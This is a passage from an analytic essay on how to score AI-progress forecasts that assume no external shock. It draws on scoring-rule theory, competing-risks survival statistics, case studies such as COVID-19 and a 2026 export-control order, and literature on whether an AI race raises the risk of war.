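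Lange also points out that even explicit terms need interpretation. Chemists who make an exception for "polymers" still have to decide whether DNA is one, and a forecaster who lists "war" will have to decide whether a naval blockade counts if nobody fires a shot. A list therefore reduces the number of disputes but doesn't end them. Lange's test suggests settling the rest by having somebody rule on the event without knowing whether the forecast came true.

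A clause also doesn't have to cover every possible cause of delay. The scientists who discovered Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, didn't know everything that makes real gases depart from it. As Lange says, they needed to know only the influences that were common enough and large enough to matter for their purposes.

The same idea helps with clauses that assume ideal conditions. Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal*, notes that many laws qualified by "other things being equal" seem to have no instances. Planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, but no planet does so exactly, because the other planets pull on it. Physicists can accept this because they can calculate whether the neglected forces are small enough to ignore. Forecasters have no comparable theory for calculating how much sooner an AI system would have arrived if every permit had come on time. A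 clause that assumes ideal conditions therefore needs a stated tolerance, such as "deliberate delays at the leading developer add up to less than three months".

Scientists can test a law many times, and Glymour's *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses* suggests that at least some hedged claims can be verified or refuted "in the limit", meaning as evidence accumulates without end. Forecasters are in a worse position because a forecast about 2030 comes due only once.

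Earman and colleagues accept that hedged statements can be useful. They suggest treating a cancer specialist's statement that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, as shorthand for a body of results, such as higher cancer rates among smokers, that scientists can test separately. A scorer could likewise identify the claims that a no-shock forecast depends on. If those claims are that computing power for training will triple each year and error rates on certain tests will halve, the scorer can check them annually, including in the years before any shock.

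### How experts explain failed forecasts

*Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports two studies of how professional observers of world politics use this freedom. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly took another course. Experts tended to reject such a claim when it threatened their preferred account of the past, a defence Tetlock summed up as "I was not almost wrong". They tended to accept one when it protected a conditional forecast that had failed, saying in effect that they had been almost right.

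Both tendencies were strongest among experts who scored high on a measure of need for closure and simplicity (a preference for definite answers and simple explanations). Experts whose forecasts had come true used such defences much less. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power, for example, could claim a near miss because the coup of August 1991 might have succeeded with better organisers. An expert could also say that the forecast's conditions had not held, that an outside shock had intervened, or that the predicted outcome was merely late.

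Some of these defences are correct. The 1991 coup may have come close to succeeding. A person with decades of evidence for a theory should not drop it after one failure. In the running example, a shock accompanies more than half of all misses, so a forecaster who says "there was a shock" after a miss will be right more often than not.

The shock causes the miss less often. If a shock never helps, and futures with a shock would otherwise have gone like the rest, then without the shock developers would have reached the milestone in half of those futures, which is 0.20 of the 0.40 probability. With the shock, the probability that they reach it is 0.04, so the shock is responsible for 0.16 of the 0.66 probability of a miss, or 24%.

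Tetlock's results suggest that one way to tell a sound defence from a convenient one is to check whether the expert applies it consistently. An expert who says a war spoiled her forecast should also accept that excuse from a rival, and should admit when one of her own forecasts came true only by luck. This tests the expert's fairness, but doesn't settle whether a particular excuse is true.

### The forecaster's dilemma

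Excusing misses means scoring only some of the outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can badly mislead. The paper focuses on extreme events, where the public often checks forecasts only after a disaster. For example, after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The scientists were acquitted only in 2015.

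The simulation has 10,000 cases. In each, a number μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and forecasts it. The "extremist" also knows μ but always forecasts μ + 2.5. A third forecaster doesn't know μ and always forecasts 0.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, top 5% of outcomes |
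|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores by far the worst on all outcomes together but the best on the top 5%, meaning outcomes above 1.64. Outcomes get that high partly because μ is high and partly through unforeseeable luck. The average outcome in this group is about 2.06, but the average μ is only 0.69, a third of that. The perfect forecast is therefore too low by about 1.37 on average, while the extremist's forecast averages about 3.19, which is too high by only 1.13.

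The general result, which Lerch and colleagues take from Gneiting and Ranjan, is easy to derive. Suppose a forecaster believes outcome y has probability g(y), and the scorer multiplies her score by a weight w(y), which is 1 for outcomes that count and 0 for the rest. If she reports the distribution F, her expected score is

Σ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) = C × Σ h(y) S(F, y)

where C = Σ w(y) g(y) is the chance that the forecast counts, and h(y) = w(y) g(y)/C. The sum on the right is the ordinary expected score of somebody who believes h. Because the scoring rule is proper, the best report is h, and h differs from her real belief g unless the weight is the same for every outcome she thinks possible.

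The forecaster's best report is the probability she assigns to the outcome given that the forecast will count. This is harmless when a war cancels the score, because the scorer wants the probability given no war. It becomes a problem when the outcome itself determines whether the forecast counts.

"Assuming no slowdown" is a clause of this type if a slowdown means that progress was slower than the forecaster expected. Every miss is then a slowdown, so only hits count toward her score. If she believes the milestone has probability q and reports p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)². She minimizes it by reporting p = 1, whether q is 0.9 or 0.01, so readers can't learn from her forecast how likely she thinks the milestone is.

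The clause is more informative if "slowdown" refers to something other than the outcome, such as growth in computing power below a stated rate. The forecast is then about what developers can achieve if computing power grows at least that fast. But the forecast covers less with each cause of progress that the forecaster adds to the clause.

A sympathetic judge can have a similar effect even if the clause is sound. Suppose the judge cancels correctly after every real shock, but also cancels a share c of the misses that occur without a shock, because he is persuaded to call some lesser event a shock. The forecaster in the running example then has a 0.30 chance of a hit that counts and a 0.30 × (1 − c) chance of a miss that counts, so her best report is 1/(2 − c).

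| Share of ordinary misses the judge excuses | Best report for someone who believes 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Choosing cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes also causes problems, because forecasters can then influence which cases are scored. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to know whether its system B predicts heavy rain better than its cheaper system A. If the agency scores only the hours in which either system forecast at least 20 mm, B's managers can add a case that favours B by forecasting exactly 20 mm. If it scores only the hours in which A forecast at least 20 mm, A's managers can prevent any comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Similarly, a review that scored only AI forecasts above 80%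 would encourage people to publish 79%. Cases should be chosen by a criterion that forecasters can't influence and that doesn't depend on the outcome.

### Weighted scoring rules

A scorer who cares more about some outcomes than others can emphasise them without rewarding distorted forecasts, usually with a weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score. For a forecast of when something will happen, the standard score adds up the Brier scores for "will it have happened by this date?" over every date. The weighted version multiplies each date's Brier score by a weight chosen beforehand.

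Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 0.10 chance by the end of 2027, 0.25 by 2028, 0.40 by 2029 and 0.50 by 2030, and developers reach it in 2029. Her four Brier scores are 0.01, 0.0625, 0.36 and 0.25, which add up to about 0.68. With a weight of 1 on the first two years and 0 on the last two, her total is about 0.07. She gets her best expected score for each year by reporting her true probability for that year, and fixed positive weights don't change that. The scoring still counts every outcome, including the one where the milestone is never reached.

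In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a weighted score that emphasised outcomes above 1.64 ranked the forecasters correctly again. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the one who always forecast 0 scored 0.019 and the extremist scored 0.575. Taggart extends the method to forecasts of a single number by splitting the squared error into parts that each reward honest forecasts. If someone forecasts 2032 and the milestone arrives in 2036, the squared error is 16. If the split is at 2034, 12 of that comes from the earlier period and 4 from the later one.

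This only partly solves the problem for no-shock forecasts. A scorer could give more weight to the next two years because a shock is less likely to interrupt them, but if war breaks out next year, the resulting miss will still count against the forecaster. She also has no reason to be careful about years that carry no weight. And weighting may not help identify the better forecaster. When Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with a slightly wrong one, tests based on the ordinary log score did at least as well as the weighted ones, and often much better.

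### COVID-19 and the 2016 survey

The COVID-19 pandemic is a good test because it began four years after a large survey of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the combined forecast in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that these questions asked respondents to assume no major negative disruption to human scientific activity. The questions about particular occupations and 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, did not include this condition.

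There is a good case that COVID-19 was a major negative disruption to science as a whole, because universities closed and many laboratory scientists lost months of work. AI research suffered much less, because people can do most of it from home. OpenAI published its GPT-3 language model in May 2020, and DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, that November. The clause refers to scientific activity in general, so, read literally, it could cancel forecasts about AI even though the pandemic hardly slowed the field.

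Whether the pandemic counts as a shock makes little difference to the combined forecast's score. Nobody had built machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025, so the 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it is scored. A respondent who had said 80% would get 0.64, and would have much more reason to argue that the pandemic voids the forecast. The clause also has no time limit, so if it is read literally, a disruption in 2020 would cancel a forecast for 2061, although science would have had four decades to catch up.

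The 32 task forecasts had no clause about major shocks, so a scorer should count them regardless of the pandemic. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers without adjusting for COVID-19. He judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, where the researchers had expected about 9, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. He describes his judgments on the tasks as somewhat subjective.

Most of the researchers' penalty came from underestimating AI, and a pandemic that slows research can't excuse that. By the figures in Levermore's table, 71% of the total penalty came from six tasks that had become feasible even though the researchers had given them only a 10% chance, including writing simple Python code and transcribing speech. Levermore also found that AI had advanced more slowly than expected in robotics and game playing. Closed laboratories could be the reason in robotics, but game playing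 needs no laboratory.

Cancelling the three robot tasks (folding laundry, assembling LEGO and winning a 5-kilometre race) would raise the average from 0.21 to 0.23. The researchers had given two of them only a 10% chance, so these were among their best forecasts.

### The June 2026 export-control order

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). The models returned 19 days later, on July 1.

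The order resembles the standard example of a shock because it was a deliberate government action that affected a leading developer. But it lasted only 19 days, about 1% of a four-year forecast, and it removed access to existing models rather than stopping Anthropic's research. It was probably too small to matter for a forecast of what developers can build, but it alone could have decided the answer to the question "Will the best publicly available model on June 30 pass this test?"

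| Clause | COVID-19 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| No pandemic or government order | Shock | Shock |
| No pandemic or order that stops the training of leading models for 90 days | No shock | No shock |
| No major negative disruption to science | Disputed | Almost certainly no shock |
| Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Condition fails | Condition probably fails |

If the list of shocks had no thresholds, a 19-day withdrawal would cancel every forecast for 2030. Adding thresholds makes the list reasonable for forecasts of what developers can build, but forecasts about public access would need a separate rule.

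### A model clause

The clause below is for the running example. Its thresholds are judgment calls, and a forecaster could reasonably choose others as long as she fixes them before publication. They cover chips, computing power, staff, economic output and legal orders, but not how well AI systems perform, because including that would bring back the problem with "no slowdown".

> This forecast gives the probability that AI developers will reach the milestone by December 31, 2030, if no shock begins between January 1, 2027 and that date. A shock is any of the following: (1) a war, blockade or natural disaster that cuts world output of advanced AI chips by at least half for 90 days in a row; (2) a pandemic that leaves at least a quarter of the staff of the five largest AI developers unable to work, at home or elsewhere, for 90 days in a row; (3) a fall of at least 5% in world economic output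 in one calendar year, by International Monetary Fund figures; (4) government orders that stop at least two of the five largest AI developers from training new models for 90 days in a row; or (5) any other event from outside the AI industry that puts at least half of the world's AI computing power out of use for 90 days in a row. Technical difficulties and falls in AI investment are not shocks. If an interruption under 1, 2, 4 or 5 lasts between 30 and 89 days, the deadline moves back by the same number of days, but shorter interruptions don't change it. If a shock occurs, the scorer cancels the score, whether or not developers have reached the milestone. A judge with no stake in the forecast, named before publication, reviews possible shocks every three months. The judge sees evidence about the size and length of each event, but none about progress towards the milestone. Each ruling is final.

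Item 5 covers the solar storm and anything else the forecaster didn't think of, while the threshold stops her from using it for every setback. Under the rule for shorter interruptions, the forecast still stands after a partial shock. The forecaster also still has an incentive to be honest, because the length of the interruption sets the new deadline and she can't change that deadline afterwards.

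Keeping a judge ignorant of the outcome is hard if the milestone is famous, since by 2031 everyone may know whether developers reached it. The quarterly reviews largely avoid this problem, because the judge will rule on a war in 2028, for example, long before the forecast is due. They also stop the forecaster from waiting until the forecast has missed and then searching four years of news for a shock to excuse it. They work less well for a shock in late 2030, or one that begins after developers have reached the milestone. In those cases the judge has to rely mostly on the numerical thresholds.

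Before publishing the clause, the forecaster can test it by asking two people to apply it separately to past events, including COVID-19, the June 2026 order and the financial crisis of 2008. If they disagree, she should rewrite the clause. Otherwise, she can attach their rulings as examples for a later judge to compare a new event with.

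## When faster AI progress makes a shock more likely

Even with a clear clause and an impartial judge, a scorer who cancels scores after shocks tests forecasts only in futures without a shock. If faster AI progress makes shocks more likely, those futures tend to be ones in which AI advanced more slowly. A milestone is then less likely given that no shock happens than it would be if someone prevented shocks, and a forecaster can be right about one probability and wrong about the other.

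### Fast and slow worlds

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI research is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. The milestone has a hazard of 0.30 per year if research is easy (the fast world) and 0.05 if it is hard (the slow world). A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among cases where it hasn't occurred yet. With a constant hazard h, the chance of the event within t years is 1 − e^(−ht), so a hazard of 0.30 gives a 26% chance in the first year and 78% over five years.

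Shocks are also more common in the fast world, perhaps because rapid progress alarms rival governments. The hazard is 0.20 in the fast world and 0.05 in the slow one. Within each world, the timing of shocks is independent of the timing of the milestone.

| Over five years | Fast world | Slow world | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone if nothing interrupts | 0.777 | 0.221 | 0.499 |
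| Chance of no shock | 0.368 | 0.779 | 0.573 |
| Share of the futures without a shock | 0.321 | 0.679 | 1.000 |

If somebody prevented every shock and otherwise left AI research alone, the two worlds would stay equally likely and the milestone would have a probability of about 0.50. But if no shock merely happens to occur, she is probably in the slow world, and the probability is

0.321 × 0.777 + 0.679 × 0.221 ≈ 0.40

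Her no-shock forecast is 0.40 and her counterfactual forecast is 0.50. Cancelling scores after shocks rewards the no-shock forecast. Forecasters who model only computing power and software, as the AI Futures Project mostly does, will probably produce something closer to 0.50, because their models don't make the fast world less likely when no shock occurs. Someone who published 0.50 with a no-shock clause would score an average of 0.01 worse than someone who published 0.40 on each forecast that is still scored.

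The size of the gap depends on how common shocks are and how strongly they depend on AI progress. In every row below, the probability would have been 0.50 if shocks had been prevented.

| Shock hazard in the fast world | Shock hazard in the slow world | Probability given no shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

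As in the original example, the shock hazard in the fourth row is four times as high in the fast world, but shocks are so rare that this hardly matters. In the last row, fast progress makes shocks less likely, so the no-shock forecast overestimates what preventing shocks would achieve.

### Dates as survival times

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death, that time is censored if the records end before the event happens. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, studied how long customers kept their subscriptions to the music service KKBox. The records stopped on January 29, 2017, so for anyone who still subscribed on that day, they knew only that any cancellation would come later. A war that stops AI research censors the date of a milestone in the same way.

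Statisticians call events competing risks when any of them could come first. In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) distinguishes an event's crude probability, which applies when all the risks are present, from its net probability, which would apply if it were the only risk. For an AI milestone, the crude probability is the chance that it arrives by the deadline and before any shock. The net probability is the chance that it would arrive by the deadline if shocks had been prevented.

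A simpler example has only one kind of world, with a milestone hazard of 0.15 and an independent shock hazard of 0.10. The five-year net probability is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 0.53. For the crude probability, the combined hazard is 0.25, and 60% of first events are milestones, so it is

(0.15 / 0.25) × (1 − e^(−1.25)) ≈ 0.43

A shock comes first with probability 0.285, and neither event occurs with probability 0.287. Because the two risks are independent here, the probability of the milestone given five years without a shock is also 0.53.

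Dropping only the histories in which a shock came first gives 0.428 / (0.428 + 0.287), or 0.60. This is too high because it includes early hits that a later shock should have removed from the count.

### Why the record of first events isn't enough

A scorer could not learn how strongly shocks depend on AI progress even if she could watch an unlimited number of separate histories and record which event came first in each, and when. Tsiatis proved that any set of such records is consistent with the two events being independent.

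His proof constructs the independent version from two hazards. The milestone hazard at each moment is the rate at which milestones are occurring as first events, divided by the share of histories in which neither event has occurred. The shock hazard is calculated the same way. Two independent events with these hazards produce exactly the same record as the original pair.

In the two-world example, this gives a single imaginary world where the milestone hazard falls from 0.175 to 0.080 over five years, while the shock hazard falls from 0.125 to 0.068. The probabilities of which event comes first, and when, are the same as in the mixture of fast and slow worlds. But if shocks were prevented, the milestone would have a probability of 0.45 in the imaginary world and 0.50 in the mixture. Someone who had seen only first events couldn't tell which figure was right.

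The error can be much larger. In Tsiatis's example with two diseases, the true net chance of dying from the first within five units of time is 0.39 by his formulas, while a calculation that assumes independence gives 0.83. He also warns researchers not to take a good fit to the data as support for independence, because an independent model can always be made to fit.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which information about the individual cases overturns the negative result. For AI, that might mean measuring how growth in computing power affects milestones and shocks separately, but this would require many histories, and researchers have only one. They therefore have to judge the link between AI progress and shocks mainly from arguments about how governments and companies behave.

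### Bounds without assuming independence

The record of first events limits the net probability, however shocks and AI progress are linked. Peterson published the lowest and highest possible values in 1976. The lowest applies if none of the histories interrupted by a shock would have reached the milestone by the deadline, and the highest applies if all of them would have. In the one-world example, the net probability must therefore lie between 0.43 and 0.71. The upper limit is the sum of 0.43 and the 0.29 probability that a shock comes first, added before rounding.

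Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, show that a forecaster's choice between these limits at one date restricts her choices at other dates. A history that would have reached the milestone by year three would also have reached it by year five, so the difference between the net probability and its lower bound can't shrink over time. At year three the bounds are 0.32 and 0.53. A forecaster who claims 0.53 is 0.21 above the lower bound. The lower bound at year five is 0.43, so her figure for that year must be at least 0.43 + 0.21 = 0.64.

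Bounds of 0.43 to 0.71 are too wide for most purposes. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, narrow them by limiting how strongly the event and censoring are linked. They measure the link as the ratio of the event's hazard among cases already censored to its hazard among cases not yet censored. A ratio of 1 gives the usual estimate under independence. For AI, a ratio of 2 would mean that histories already hit by a shock would have been reaching the milestone at twice the rate of those not yet hit, had the shock not happened.

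If the ratio stays between 0.5 and 2, the bounds in the one-world example narrow to 0.48 and 0.59. In the two-world example, the ratio starts at about 1.4 and reaches 2.0, the top of that range, by year five. A forecaster who expects a stronger link between AI progress and shocks than in that example therefore needs wider bounds.

Slud and Rubinstein tried this on 167 men from a prostate cancer trial who had died of cardiovascular causes. They treated fatal heart attacks as the event and deaths from strokes or pulmonary embolism as censoring. Peterson's bounds put the chance of surviving 51 months without a fatal heart attack between 17% and 43%, and limiting the ratio narrowed this to between 26% and 36%. In their other examples, assuming independence caused a noticeable error only when censoring was heavy and closely related to the risk of death. When two-thirds of the cases were censored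 and the link was strong, the usual method gave a survival probability of 0.31 instead of the true 0.20. Those conditions are unlikely to hold for a forecast about next year but could hold for one twenty years ahead.

### Weighting the forecasts that escape

If a scorer can observe what links shocks to progress, she can correct for it. For example, if a fast world has a 0.37 chance of avoiding a shock, she can multiply the score of each fast-world forecast that wasn't interrupted by a shock by 1/0.37, so that it also counts for those that were. Graf and colleagues applied this idea to the Brier score in 1999. Chen and colleagues' decision markets also divide scores by a probability, but to stop experts from steering the decision.

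For a forecast p that the milestone will arrive by time t, the weighted Brier score is

(1/n) × Σ [ (1 − p)² × A / G(T) + p² × B / G(t) ]

Here n is the number of forecasts. A is 1 if the milestone arrives by the deadline and before any shock, and T is the date the milestone arrives. B is 1 if neither the milestone nor a shock occurs by the deadline. G(u) is the chance of reaching time u without a shock. A forecast interrupted by a shock adds zero but still counts in n.

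A milestone that would arrive at time T has probability G(T) of arriving before any shock. When it does, its score is weighted by 1/G(T), so on average it counts once. The same is true of misses, so the weighted score has the same expected value as an ordinary Brier score with no censoring, as Kvamme and Borgan show. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the net probability.

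The table shows the results of applying the weights to 1,000 futures from each world, with rounded figures. A miss counts 2.72 times in the fast world and 1.28 times in the slow one. A hit counts between once and as many times as a miss in the same world, depending on how late it comes.

| World | Milestone first | Shock first | Neither | Weighted hits | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
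| Fast | 551 | 367 | 82 | 777 | 223 |
| Slow | 197 | 197 | 607 | 221 | 779 |

The weighted hits add up to 998 out of 2,000, which recovers the 0.50. The scorer doesn't need very exact weights. If she estimated the fast world's shock hazard at 0.10 when it was really 0.20, and divided by the total weight instead of n, the best report would still be 0.49.

She does need to know which world each forecast was in. If she uses one estimate of G for all of them, the best report is 0.45, the same as when independence was assumed. Gerds and Schumacher proved in 2006 that the weights can vary with measured characteristics, as long as censoring and the event are independent given those characteristics. A scorer of AI forecasts might use growth in computing power or in research spending. But if a government orders a halt because of a result that only it and one company have seen, no public measurement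 will capture the link.

The method also fails if some futures have no chance of avoiding a shock. If everyone in the fast world knew that a shock would arrive in year three, only fast-world forecasts where the milestone came earlier would count. All of these would be hits, so the best report for that world would be 1. Kvamme and Borgan think something similar happened with KKBox. They deliberately trained one model on data that left out customers once their records ended, which exaggerates how many people cancel. Yet for long periods this model got better weighted scores than a sound one, even when the weights took account of customers' characteristics.

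A forecast that had only a small chance of escaping a shock, but did, could also dominate the average. In the fast world, a forecast that gets through 24 years without a shock would receive a weight of e^4.8, or about 121. Kvamme and Borgan suggest capping the weight, for example at 100, which makes the score less erratic but slightly biased.

When the link between AI progress and shocks is unobserved, a scorer can assume its form. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, use a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one, to estimate when each censored event would have occurred. Across 12 datasets where they simulated the outcomes so they knew the right answer, this reduced the error of the weighted score by 12–16% on average. The gain is modest, and the scorer has to choose the strength of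 the link, which can't be determined from data that record only whichever event came first.

*Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) makes no assumption about the link and calculates the best and worst scores a forecaster could have received. Each censored forecast p adds |1 − 2p| to the width of the range, so a forecast of 0.5 adds nothing. The table shows the ranges in the one-world example for three people who each make the same forecast many times.

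| Forecast | Lowest possible Brier score | Highest possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The ranges for 0.8 and 0.9 overlap, but the person who said 0.8 certainly did better. If all the interrupted histories would have reached the milestone, 0.8 has the better score, 0.21 against 0.24. If none would have, it still has the better score, 0.38 against 0.47. Komiyama and Matsuda's method finds such results by applying the same hidden outcomes to both forecasters. It can't rank 0.5 against 0.8 here. In their three applications, the data alone confirmed the ranking from the weighted score only for mortgage repayments, where there was little censoring.

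### Does AI progress make war more likely?

Most recent work on this link concerns war between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several ways a race could lead to war. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Unlike missiles, AI capabilities are hard to count, so both sides might expect to win. A state that feared falling permanently behind might attack while it still could. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state project to build superintelligence would probably provoke adversaries to threaten or use force to stop it.

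Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that faster AI progress would make war more likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. AI could even make war less likely, by reducing scarcity or by helping states to monitor arms control agreements.

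Some of these doubts would weaken as AI advances. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The newsletter Import AI asked whether the AI race makes war more likely and summarized the answer from a RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". If so, the risk of war depends on what leaders expect of AI as well as on what it can do, and prominent forecasts could affect that risk.

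An attack timed this way would particularly damage a no-shock forecast, because it would remove the futures that were about to reach the milestone. Peterson's upper bound, 0.71 in the one-world example, describes this case, in which every interrupted history would have reached the milestone by the deadline without the shock. The weights could correct for this only if the scorer kept updating them as progress became visible.

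An earlier RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), suggests that the main danger may come later. It concludes that preventive war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to keep a rival from gaining one. If the milestone is AGI, a war to preserve a monopoly would begin after developers had reached it.

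A war that follows the milestone doesn't prevent it from being observed, but a no-shock clause that covers the whole period would still exclude the milestone from scoring. If reaching the milestone in the one-world example brings a 0.2 chance of an additional war before the five years end, the probability of the milestone given no shock falls from 0.53 to 0.47, even though AI research is no harder. The weighted score avoids this because it uses only the probability of no shock up to the date of the milestone.

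Experts disagree about when the danger is greatest. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debates whether it comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons and faster decisions make it harder for great powers to restrain the proxies they support, so regional conflicts become more likely to draw them in.

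All of this rests on argument rather than measurement. Some link between AI progress and war is plausible, particularly close to AGI. But if preventive war is as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash think, a gap as large as the one between 0.40 and 0.50 would have to come partly from other shocks.

Rendall and colleagues themselves cite AI Impacts' 2047 date without its no-shock clause, and then argue that AI could cause a war.

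### Regulation and pauses

Faster AI progress could make government restrictions either more or less likely. The US export-control order of June 2026 applied to Anthropic's two most advanced models, which suggests that governments restrict the most capable systems first. A serious accident could also lead a government to halt training. According to a RAND (2026) paper, damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as autonomous systems spread.

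But faster progress can also make governments less willing to intervene. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration wants to win the race with China by removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers". A rival's rapid progress could therefore raise the chance of war while lowering the chance of a pause. For shocks that faster progress makes less likely, such as a pause, the no-shock forecast would overestimate what prevention would achieve, as in the row with 0.60.

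Shared fear might reverse this again. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between states and finds that adding growing risks from misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. An agreement to stop large training runs would count as a shock under most clauses, and would be most likely if AI had advanced far enough to frighten both sides.

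A forecaster who wants to convert a no-shock forecast into a counterfactual one should estimate separately how AI progress affects each kind of shock on her list. A single estimate for all shocks would hide the differences between them.

### When a shock speeds AI up

A war could accelerate AI progress as well as interrupt it, as the Second World War accelerated the development of nuclear weapons. Even in peacetime, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI in 2024. RAND researchers who modelled the race found that the incentives will favour faster development until countries have ways to coordinate.

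Suppose a shock in the one-world example changes the milestone's hazard from then on, instead of always stopping research. The net probability and the probability given no shock both remain 0.53, and only the unconditional probability changes.

| Effect of a shock on the milestone's hazard | Unconditional probability within five years |
|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 0.43 |
| Halves | 0.48 |
| Stays the same | 0.53 |
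| Doubles | 0.59 |

If wars double the hazard, an unconditional forecast should be higher than a no-shock forecast, so a reader who routinely lowers no-shock forecasts to allow for war will make them worse.

The same war might both speed up AI and slow it down, because governments could spend far more on AI while losing the means to build it. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which Rendall and colleagues consider a likely place for a conflict between the United States and China. Data centres are vulnerable as well. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A war that cut off Taiwan's chips would probably slow AI for several years whatever governments spent, because new chip factories take years to build. A long period of hostility that left the factories intact could easily speed it up.

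We can still observe when the milestone is reached after a shock of this kind, but the date is a poor test of a forecast that assumed no shock. A forecast could come true because of a wartime programme, which is one more reason to cancel hits as well as misses.

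## Estimating what would have happened without the shock

In the running example, the war cancels the scores of both the 0.5 and the 0.95 forecasts. To compare them anyway, a scorer has to estimate how AI development would have gone if something had prevented the war.

A scorer can try to estimate what would have happened without the shock in four main ways: put the inputs that actually occurred into the forecaster's model, remove an estimate of the shock's effect, test the forecaster in a simulated world, or compare the forecast with those of other skilled people. All four test the counterfactual forecast, which can differ from the no-shock forecast when AI progress affects the risk of a shock. A forecaster who agrees to such a test should therefore publish both forecasts.

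### Using the inputs that occurred

A climate projection combines a model of how temperature responds to greenhouse gases and other influences with an assumption about how those influences will change. Climate scientists call the combined effect of these influences on the planet's energy balance "forcing" and measure it in watts per square metre. They have no special ability to predict emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and politics. If emissions grow more slowly than a projection assumed, the projection will be too warm even if its temperature model is right.

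*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with temperatures up to 2017. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its warming trend and the observed one included zero. Ten passed, four overestimated warming and three underestimated it. But eight of the 17 assumed forcing that was clearly stronger or weaker than what occurred.

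To separate the physics from the assumptions, they compared how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing. They didn't need to run the old models again, because they could calculate this from published figures:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing. F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. TCR stands for transient climate response, roughly the warming when a gradual rise has doubled carbon dioxide. For example, if the temperature rose by 0.5°C while forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre, the implied TCR would be 1.85°C. In practice, they estimated ΔT/ΔF as the slope of a regression of temperature on forcing.

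By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed. The correction turned five failures into passes and one pass into a failure. The new failure was a 1970 projection by Mitchell, whose model was too sensitive to forcing but left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so the two errors had cancelled out. A scorer who corrected the inputs only for forecasts that had missed would not notice a lucky hit like this one. The projections' mean skill score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming.

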